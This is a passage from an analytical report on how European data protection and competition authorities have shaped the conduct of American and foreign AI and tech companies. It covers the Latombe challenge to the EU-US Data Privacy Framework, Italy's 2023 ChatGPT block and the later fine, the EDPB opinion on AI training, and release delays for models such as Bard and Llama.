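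*Case C-703/25 P* (2025), the notice of the appeal in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out four grounds. Latombe argues that members of the Data Protection Review Court lack independence because of how the American government appoints and can remove them, and that the court is not "established by law" because the executive created it. The other two grounds concern American agencies' ability to collect data in bulk without first asking a judge or independent authority, and the president's ability to secretly add to the list of purposes for which they do so.

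Since then the US Supreme Court has made the framework easier to attack. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it upheld the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices the promises companies make under the framework. EU law requires independent supervision of personal data. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for the transfers. But Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that two officials who run the framework, Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department and Louisa Klingvall of the Commission, told a conference in November that the ruling did not threaten it.

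Their confidence deserves some skepticism, because both are partly responsible for keeping the framework alive, and the Commission was also confident in the two arrangements that the court struck down. On the other hand, the grounds Latombe filed in October 2025 concern intelligence agencies and the review court, not the FTC, so the Supreme Court's ruling may matter more in a future case than in this one. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington, and that still seems fair.

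A third annulment would also hurt Europeans. Thousands of European organisations rely on American cloud providers, according to The Hague Insider's *Could a US Supreme Court ruling bring down the EU-US Data Privacy* (2026). This gives the Commission a strong reason to keep finding American protection adequate, and helps to explain why a student, a member of parliament and a court have put more pressure on Washington than the Commission has.

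### Did Washington change more than Meta?

On data transfers, European pressure seems to have changed the American government's rules more than Meta's conduct. Meta sent Europeans' data to the United States before 2015 and was still sending it in 2026, though the legal basis changed several times. Over the same period, an American president restricted the intelligence agencies by executive order and set up a new review body for foreigners' complaints. That body is open only to people from countries that the US attorney general has designated, which include the EU's members, so Americans cannot use it. It is hard to see why Washington would have designed it this way except to satisfy the Court of Justice. The United States has also joined the Latombe case as a party and now defends its surveillance rules before a European court.

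Crediting Meta's warning with this would go too far, because the 2020 judgment put every company that sent personal data across the Atlantic at legal risk, and Washington was protecting all of that trade. The change is also less durable than a new statute, since it was made by a presidential order that a later president can revoke, and Congress has not written the protections for Europeans into law. People outside the intelligence agencies can't easily check how much less data the agencies collect, so the comparison is between American rules and Meta's actual conduct.

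The reading is also wrong outside data transfers. European authorities made Meta change its legal basis for showing personalised adverts and offer Europeans choices that it did not offer elsewhere, a dispute that later continued under the Digital Markets Act. Meta could remove the obstacle in that dispute because it lay in Meta's own business.

TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, could not count on a diplomatic agreement to solve its data-transfer problem, because no one expected Beijing to create a review court for Europeans. It had to change its own systems instead. In May 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million because staff in China could access European users' data, and ordered it to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months. TikTok had already promised to spend €12 billion over ten years on storing European data in Europe and controlling access to it, far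 more than Meta ever offered to do. Fear of a ban in the United States may also have contributed to that promise.

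## Italy's order against ChatGPT and other national blocks on AI services

The proceedings against Meta and TikTok ran for years while Europeans kept using both services. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster under the same law. It ordered OpenAI to stop handling the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there almost immediately. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no lead authority at the time.

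### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, potentially including 440 Italians. OpenAI told the people affected and notified the Irish authority, because it was about to set up a subsidiary in Ireland. It did not notify the Garante, which learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation. ChatGPT was less than four months old and already had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that later closed the case.

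The Garante's president signed an emergency order on 30 March. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists its four grounds. OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT gave false information about real people. It also had no age check, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to reply.

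OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy. According to ISACA's *AI Systems Training Pause Sought*, anyone connecting from an Italian internet address saw a notice that OpenAI had disabled ChatGPT at the Garante's request. The company also refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March.

Geoblocking stopped OpenAI from collecting new data from Italian users, but it didn't address the company's earlier use of web pages about Italians to train its models. Many of those Italians had never used ChatGPT, and OpenAI continued to offer the models outside Italy.

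On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet the Garante, and the two sides spoke by video two days later. The Garante was also under some pressure, since Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, had publicly called the block disproportionate. On 11 April the Garante set out nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the block if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. The other two, an information campaign and a proper age check, had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

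### What OpenAI changed, and for whom

| The Garante's condition | What OpenAI did | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how training uses their data | Published a notice and a fuller privacy policy | Worldwide, since anyone could read them |
| Let people object to training on data about them from other sources | Added an online form, open to non-users | Europe |
| Correct false statements about people, or delete the data | Accepted deletion requests, but said it was still researching correction | Europe |
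| Show the privacy notice before sign-up | Put links on the home, login and sign-up pages, and a welcome screen for returning users | Links on the general site; welcome screen in Italy |
| Stop citing the user's contract as the legal basis for training | Relied on "legitimate interests" | Europe, where the GDPR requires a legal basis |
| Let users keep their own chats out of training | Offered an opt-out form | Europe |
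| Ask users their age | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a confirmation | Italy |
| Verify users' ages | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company | Italy |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | Bought newspaper notices and gave an interview | Italy |

The Garante had asked for the objection and correction tools "at least" for people connecting from Italy, and OpenAI extended them to the whole of Europe. This was sensible, because OpenAI might otherwise have soon had to rebuild them for another country. Any other national authority could have issued a similar order, and the authorities had just set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports.

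Far fewer of OpenAI's changes reached people outside Europe. When the service returned, the Garante said OpenAI had given additional information to Europeans and "in some cases" to non-Europeans, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). On 25 April, OpenAI gave all users a setting to keep their chats out of training, but Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that this came from months of earlier work and not from the Italian ban. The timing makes it likely that the ban had some influence, though nobody outside the company can say how much.

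The age check remained the change most specific to Italy. Users could verify their age by taking a selfie, scanning an identity document or authorising a tiny card payment. Yoti estimated age from selfies with an average error of 1.79 years. Whichever method users chose, it passed on only the result. OpenAI announced a general age-prediction system for ChatGPT in September 2025, after an American family sued it over their teenage son's death.

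OpenAI arguably conceded very little. It did not retrain a model or discard any training data. It told the Garante that users had been able to opt out of training through customer support since the launch, and through an online form since February 2023. Its privacy policy had mentioned legitimate interests since 14 March, two weeks before the order. ThePrint reported that the new objection form required people to supply detailed personal information, and prompts as evidence that ChatGPT was using their data.

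The Garante asked OpenAI for a modest list of changes, and OpenAI made nearly all of them in 17 days. One was a real gain, since it gave Europeans who had never used ChatGPT a form for objecting to the use of their data. The case is good evidence that a threat of exclusion can quickly get a company to make cheap changes. It is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have accepted an expensive one, such as removing Italians' data from its models, because the Garante never required one.

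### The fine and the appeal

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 turnover and below the 4% maximum. It attributed €9 million to the missing legal basis, the poor privacy notices and the lack of age checks, and €320,000 to the unreported data breach.

The remaining €5.68 million was for the information campaign. OpenAI had placed notices in *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and Murati had given *La Repubblica* an interview. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not agreed the plan with it beforehand and that the campaign was unlikely to reach enough people. More than a third of the fine was therefore for poorly carrying out a condition that was due only after the service had resumed. OpenAI had met the conditions for ending the block much more carefully.

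OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it called the fine disproportionate and appealed. According to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period under investigation. That implies revenue of roughly €0.8 million, so a month without Italy cost OpenAI very little in sales. It probably cared more about not losing 1.8 million early users to competitors and about preventing similar orders in larger countries.

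The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The judgment depended on the timing of the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante formally opened its case for a fine on 26 January 2024. Twenty days later, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU headquarters and became the lead authority. The Garante kept the case, arguing that it could still punish infringements that had ended before then. It sent Ireland only the continuing ones, including the complaint that ChatGPT gave out false information about people.

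The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company sets up its EU headquarters before a final decision. The Garante pointed out that the opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements, but the court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court ruled on only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. The only further appeal is to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court.

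*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) sums up the record in its title as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". The count seems to leave out a smaller Italian fine over the chatbot Replika, but the contrast it draws is fair. The emergency order changed OpenAI's conduct within a month, while the company's fine took 19 months to arrive and lasted 16 months.

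The judgment also suggests that the Garante could not easily repeat what it did in 2023, because OpenAI now has a lead authority in Dublin. Other national authorities can still use the GDPR's urgency procedure, but only on their own territory and for no more than three months, unless the European Data Protection Board supports going further. A foreign AI company can therefore reduce its exposure to 27 separate regulators by opening a real headquarters in one EU country.

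### What the block cost Italians

The best-known statistic about the ban, that it halved the output of Italian programmers, comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, which appeared while ChatGPT was still offline in Italy. They compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France before and after the ban, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

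The 50% figure covers only users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only software releases, meaning finished versions that others can download. On an average day, about 2.4% of these users published a release. In the first two working days of the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, and the difference then disappeared. Broader measures of coding activity showed no significant change, and there was none among users who listed no organisation.

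Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on either side of the ban. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users became about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that they could not easily spot, though they allow that it may simply have distracted them. Their measure of experience is crude because it depends on whether someone opened a GitHub account before 2017.

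Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian users' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, code reviews, discussions and other forms of knowledge sharing rose by 9.6%. In this study, novices gained the most productivity from ChatGPT.

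The longer window is better suited to software, where a project can take weeks, and four days just before Easter are weak evidence for any conclusion. But a longer window also leaves more time for unrelated events in Italy, and because only Italy had the ban, researchers using either method could mistake the effects of such events for those of the ban. A small loss of output seems more likely than none, but the evidence does not support a figure near 50%. Programmers could also use substitutes such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was built on OpenAI's technology but not affected by the ban.

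Many Italians looked for a way around the block. The usual tool is a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points higher than it would otherwise have been on the first working day of the ban, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that disguises where people connect from, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Bonabi and colleagues found that VPN searches fell back when the ban ended, as one would expect if people had wanted VPNs to reach ChatGPT, although the searches don't show whether people went on to use one.

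Kikuchi (2024), in *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models*, tried to detect the ban in data from OONI, a project whose volunteers test internet connections for censorship. Kikuchi counted "invalid" web requests in Italy, found a drop, and fitted a statistical model that switches between several hidden states. The study adds almost nothing because it gets both the start and end dates of the ban wrong (27 March and 11 April) and has no comparison country. The counts may also fall simply because fewer volunteers run the test. OpenAI blocked Italian users on its own servers, so a test for interference by networks would probably have missed the block.

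The immediate harm from a cut-off therefore falls mainly on users, particularly those who can't get around it. Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so a student at home could reach ChatGPT more easily than an office worker. But VPN access did little to relieve the pressure on OpenAI, because a company cannot build a business in a country on customers who have to disguise their location.

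### Replika, DeepSeek and Clearview

The Garante has also acted against three other AI companies, with quite different results.

Replika is a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante told its American maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data. The app had no age check and gave sexual replies even to users who said they were children. Luka negotiated, and in June the Garante agreed to lift the block if the company improved its privacy notice and kept minors out. In the weeks around the February order, Luka also switched off erotic role-play for users everywhere, then restored it in March for people who had joined before February. The Italian order may have contributed to this change, but Luka had other reasons to worry about sexual content. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found that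 its new age check still had serious gaps. As with OpenAI, the threat of losing users led to quick changes, but they were not very thorough.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a free chatbot in January 2025 that reached millions of downloads within days. The Garante asked the company what personal data it collected and from which sources. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, an answer the Garante called completely unsatisfactory. The Garante ordered a block two days after its request, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The DeepSeek case and the risks to personal data*. Chiara (2025) dates the announcement to 30 January.

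OpenAI had enforced the ChatGPT block itself, but the Garante depended on others to block DeepSeek. Although the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, people who had already installed it could generally still use it. A block can keep Italians' chats from going to China, but DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so an Italian company can run one on its own computers even if the app is blocked.

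DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. After the country's privacy authority had new downloads suspended in February 2025, the company admitted that it had neglected Korean law, appointed a local representative and changed its privacy policy. The app returned in April. DeepSeek later became more cooperative in Italy too, and promised the competition authority clearer warnings that its chatbot can generate false information. Its first reply to the Garante may therefore have been the reaction of a small company overwhelmed by sudden fame rather than a settled decision to do without Europe.

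Clearview AI, an American company, built its facial recognition service on photographs from the internet and sells searches mainly to American police forces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 and, like other authorities, ordered it to delete Europeans' facial data. France added €5.2 million when Clearview did not comply. With the Dutch fine, which Clearview called unenforceable, the total is over €95 million. Clearview has not paid most of it.

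Clearview's European business had never gone much beyond trials by police forces, so it had few sales to protect there. Obeying would also have been expensive, because a photograph does not show whether the person in it lives in Italy. The company conceded more in the United States, where a plaintiff could reach its assets and customers. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union under an Illinois privacy law and agreed not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the country.

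The Garante acted against all four companies under the GDPR, so neither the regulator nor the law explains why the results differed. The obvious difference is how much each company wanted European customers. OpenAI and Luka were trying to build a consumer business in Europe, and they negotiated. DeepSeek had many Italian users but earned little from them, and at first it refused. Clearview had almost nothing to lose and ignored the authorities.

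Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and the companies also differed in nationality, what compliance would have cost them, and whether they had anyone in Europe to answer regulators' letters. The strongest evidence comes from comparing how each company responded in different countries. DeepSeek gave way in South Korea, and Clearview gave way in the United States, where its customers are.

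European authorities have had more success acting against the potential customers of a company like Clearview than against the company itself. In 2021, Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using the service, and the Dutch authority has warned that Dutch organisations using it risk heavy fines. This helps keep Clearview out of the European market, but Europeans' faces remain in the database it sells elsewhere.

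## AI training on personal data and models released late in Europe

When the Garante let ChatGPT return to Italy in 2023, OpenAI was relying on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for training its models, and nobody had decided whether the GDPR allowed that. Every company building language models in Europe faced the same uncertainty. Many had their EU headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission had to address the question first.

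### Why training needs a legal basis

Developers train language models on large amounts of text, much of it copied from the web, that includes people's names, opinions and illnesses. Collecting and storing this data counts as "processing" under the GDPR even when the web page is public, so the developer needs a legal ground. Consent is impractical because the developer can't contact everyone mentioned on those pages. Developers usually have to rely on legitimate interests instead, since a contract doesn't cover people who have never used the product.

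A social network knows who its users are and could ask each of them for permission to train AI on their data, as the campaign group noyb wanted Meta to do. But most people ignore such requests, so a company gets far more data if silence counts as agreement (an "opt-out") than if it counts as refusal (an "opt-in").

National authorities disagreed about what the law required. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data. In September, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position, and the Board issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in December.

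The board accepted that a developer can rely on legitimate interests if it passes a three-step test. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and developing a chatbot can qualify. The developer must need the personal data for training, so it fails if it could reach the same goal with less of it or none. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect the use, and mentioning it in a privacy policy does not prove that they could.

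A developer that might fail the last step can add safeguards, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason, leaving time for them to do so before training starts, replacing real names with invented ones, or skipping websites whose owners object to scraping. Measures the GDPR already requires do not count as extra safeguards.

On Hamburg's point, the board said a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if the chance of getting a person's data out of it is insignificant, whether by examining the model directly or by asking it questions. Developers have to test this and document the results. A model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

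Whether a model contains personal data matters because the GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law while training it. If the model contains personal data, an authority can order the developer to delete some or all of the training data or, in the EDPB's view, the model itself. A European company that uses someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

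An order to delete a model could cost a developer far more than losing its European customers, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. But the order would have to be proportionate, and the authority would have to consider alternatives such as retraining, so deletion of a major model seems unlikely.

The opinion did not assess any particular company, and many of its answers depend on the facts of each case. It also did not cover the GDPR's stricter rules for data about health, religion, politics and sexuality, which people often discuss on social media. The Court of Justice could still disagree with the board. But companies now knew that they did not always need consent, and that they could not assume a finished model was outside the law.

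### Meta's pause

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish authority that it planned to train its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in Europe. Users had until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. After noyb complained to 11 national authorities and the Irish authority raised its own concerns, Meta paused the plan on 14 June without a formal order. It also postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, saying that without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience".

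Meta presented a revised plan after the board's opinion, and the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes. Meta gave users more notice and a simpler objection form, which worked inside its apps and across Europe. It updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering the training data and the model's answers. It also agreed to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

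The Irish data protection authority never formally approved Meta's AI training plan. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, took the authority's statement to imply that it did not object to Meta's use of legitimate interests as a legal basis. Hamburg's authority began proceedings for an urgent order of its own but dropped them.

A German consumer association also asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found, on a preliminary examination, that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it as effectively. It also considered that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private. Training began four days later. The ruling was a success for Meta, but a court could decide differently after a full trial.

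Meta delayed its AI training by 11 months and excluded the posts of people who objected. It kept the central part of its plan, which was to use everyone else's public posts without asking for consent. The plan covered both past and future posts, according to *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025) by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Meta therefore lost little data by waiting, since most of what people posted during the pause was still there when training began. Meta can also still use a public photograph of someone who objected if a friend posted it.

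Meta did not offer its European objection form worldwide. In September 2024 a Meta executive told an Australian Senate inquiry that Australians had no equivalent, and that the company offered the European one in response to European law. Brazilians did get an opt-out, after their regulator ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training on their posts. The regulator lifted the order at the end of August, once Meta had promised to notify users and give them a way to object. Brazil's opt-out was an example of the de jure Brussels effect, and it depended on the regulator's willingness to enforce the country's GDPR-style law.

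Britain kept almost the same data protection law when it left the EU. Meta paused AI training on personal data there too in June 2024, but announced in September that it would go ahead, eight months before it started in the EU. This suggests that the length of the delay depended more on how quickly regulators decided than on the text of the law.

### X and Grok

On 7 May 2024, X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and dealt with the regulator later. In July it added a setting that let users opt out, Euronews (2024) reported.

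On 8 August the Irish authority asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X's training, the first time it had used this power as a company's lead authority. The judge remarked that X had introduced safeguards months after the training began and had not given them to all users at once. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of posts processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X made this commitment permanent on 4 September, and the authority ended the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024).

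X's undertaking covered only the posts from those 12 weeks, as The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) shows. Euronews overstated it as an agreement to permanently stop collecting EU users' data for AI training. X gave up those posts and avoided a fine, but it could continue to train on later posts by users who had not opted out, and it did not promise to withdraw any model already trained on the earlier ones.

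The opt-out setting did spread beyond the EU. X said that all its users could control whether Grok trained on their posts, and the Swiss regulator, the FDPIC, confirmed in *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025) that people in Switzerland could object. Like Microsoft's privacy tools in 2018, the setting cost little to offer everywhere.

The court case did not decide whether the training was lawful. The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025, and no decision was publicly known by early December 2026. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry in February 2026 into sexualised images made with Grok.

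By then AI agents, such as X's Grok Bot, had become a new source of training data, which can include information about people who never agreed to deal with them. In November 2026 X confirmed that it had stopped training its models on such information at the Irish authority's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a Politico report.

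### Bargaining before a launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) does most of its AI work before products reach the market, without going to court. Companies voluntarily bring their plans to the DPC, which recommends changes. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) compares this to a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can work out problems with a regulator before launching. Between 2021 and 2025 the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to Woollacott's *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (2026), 72% of the DPC's supervision decisions involved transparency, which is usually one of the easier problems to fix.

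LinkedIn's case shows how the process works when it is uneventful. In March 2025, the company told the Data Protection Commission that it wanted to train on European members' data from early November. The commission identified risks and recommended changes (*DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, 2025). LinkedIn's timetable allowed at least seven months, compared with about three in Meta's original timetable.

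On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users let their AI agents read, but had now promised not to. This is a more substantial concession than Meta's, because the companies would be giving up valuable data, whereas Meta had mostly changed notices and forms. But the commission did not name the companies or say whether the promise applies outside Europe, so outsiders can't easily check it.

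Companies negotiate with Ireland's data protection authority even though its fines take a long time to collect. The authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies have paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). An Irish court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable. A company loses users as soon as a launch is delayed, so an objection before launch can be more effective than a large fine afterwards.

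### How often Europe waited

The best data on the frequency of such delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when each reached the United States, the EU and the UK.

| | EU | UK |
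|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, once, for the web app only | None |

About nine in ten releases therefore reached the EU without a recorded delay. The 71-day wait was for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and which led a widely used index of model capabilities at the time. European developers could build it into their own software on the same day as Americans, and only the public web app came late. A legal problem with the model itself should have delayed developer access too, so Anthropic's difficulty was probably with running a consumer service in Europe.

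The GovAI report counts 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26. The report attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, mostly data protection law. Nine others appear to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced more obstacles than those limited to text.

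The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement might create new barriers (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

Delays also became less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK, though some offered certain models only to selected organisations for security reasons.

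The release dates are fairly easy to check, but the causes of the delays are much less certain. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay, and they attribute the 56 cases to regulation only "tentatively". Much of the public record on a delay comes from the company responsible for it, and a company that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame regulation for a product that wasn't ready. A company negotiating quietly with the Irish regulator, however, may not want to mention it, which biases the record the other way, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

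The British figures are useful here because a product delayed only because it was unfinished should usually reach London and Paris at about the same time, unless it lacked French-language support. British and EU laws are also similar, so the researchers attribute the EU's higher rate of delay to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. A comparison with more countries would be more convincing. If Canada and Japan waited as often as the EU, many of the delays might only reflect companies launching at home first.

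The percentages also count every release equally, whether it was a flagship or a minor variant, so they are a poor measure of how much Europeans lost. John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design rules. That is reasonable, but policymakers would also need to know how much people gained from the privacy protections that companies added during the delays.

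Commentators often claim more than the evidence supports. Fortune (2025) grouped late launches by OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together and blamed Europe's laws for them. Apple attributed the delay of its AI features mainly to competition rules, which are separate from the rules on training data.

### Bard and Llama

Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, is the clearest case of a regulator holding up a launch. Google opened it to the United States and Britain in March 2023 and to about 180 countries and territories in May, but not to the EU. It planned an EU launch for mid-June, but the Irish authority said Google had not given it a detailed briefing or its assessment of the privacy risks, and the launch did not go ahead. Bard arrived in the EU on 13 July with clearer information and more user controls, and Google promised to send the authority a report after three months.

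The regulator asked for specific documents, Google provided them, and Bard launched in the EU about a month later. But the request explains only the last month of the delay. Bard also reached Canada late, in February 2024, and for much of the delay there Google was fighting a Canadian law that made it pay news publishers. Google may have been cautious about Canadian law generally, or it may have found the delay useful in that dispute.

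Meta publishes its Llama models for anyone to download under a licence. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It told the news site Axios that its concern was the GDPR, not the AI Act. The terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave no rights over the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta used the same exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. Every Llama 4 model was multimodal, so the exclusion covered the whole release.

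The exclusion did not stop Europeans from using a product that contained the model if a company outside the EU had built it. Someone in Berlin could use an app that an American developer had built on Llama 4, but could not lawfully build one. This limited Meta's own dealings with EU customers and left other companies responsible for their products. It also put European developers and start-ups at a disadvantage, and they are the most likely to complain to their governments.

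### Caution or pressure

Companies may delay releases because they don't know what the law requires. Launching a few months late loses some early users, but launching unlawfully could lead to an order like Italy's or, in theory, an order to delete the model, so it would be prudent to wait for guidance. Another possible explanation is that companies withhold products so that voters and businesses feel deprived and blame the regulator. That would reverse the market access leverage, with companies threatening Europe with the loss of their products.

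Meta's conduct gives some support to both. When it announced the exclusion, it had already stopped the training on European posts and the EDPB had not yet given its opinion, so the uncertainty was real. But in September 2024, days before releasing Llama 3.2, Meta also organised an open letter from European companies and researchers. The letter warned that Europe was falling behind and asked for quick, clear decisions that would let companies train AI on European data. The exclusion was a ready example of the problem the letter described.

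The European launch of Meta AI is stronger evidence that Meta had overstated its case. In June 2024 the company said it could not launch a good assistant in Europe without training on Europeans' posts. In March 2025 it launched a text-only version there, using a model it had not trained on EU users' data. This version was more limited than the American one, so Meta's claim had some basis, but European posts were clearly not essential.

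Meta's rival OpenAI already offered Europeans a model that could interpret images, and the French company Mistral had released one for download two weeks before Llama 3.2. If the law made such models too risky to offer, these companies should have held back too. Meta could answer that it had more to fear because it owned a vast collection of Europeans' photographs and was already in a dispute about using them. That is plausible, but withholding a finished model from the EU does not undo anything the developer did while training it.

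Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether a company delayed a launch out of legal caution or to put pressure on politicians. They would show lawyers estimating legal risks if the motive was caution, and lobbyists helping to choose the launch date if it was pressure. Without them, researchers could compare when delays end and what companies withhold. A cautious company should launch soon after a regulator clarifies the rule, and should withhold only the features that the rule affects. A company applying pressure would be more likely to keep waiting until politicians offered to change the law, and to withhold products that its competitors were selling without trouble.

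The absence of delays in early 2026 does not show what caused the earlier ones. By then, regulators had explained how the GDPR applied to training, and in November 2025 the Commission had proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that legitimate interests can cover AI development. That proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, was still before the European Parliament when Markeviciute wrote about the study in 2026. If Parliament rejects the proposal and companies keep launching on time, caution will look like the better explanation for the earlier delays.

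## Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act

Apple blamed the competition rules in the Digital Markets Act for delaying its AI features in Europe. Under ordinary competition law, a regulator has to prove that a company abused its position, and the appeals can take years. In July 2026, as PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* (2026) notes, the Court of Justice confirmed a €4.125 billion fine against Google over its Android business, eight years after the Commission's decision. The Digital Markets Act instead lists gatekeepers' duties in advance.

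### From designation to fine

The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, and runs a "core platform service" with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. These services include app stores, search engines, social networks and operating systems. The first six gatekeepers, designated in September 2023, were Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (TikTok's parent), Meta and Microsoft.

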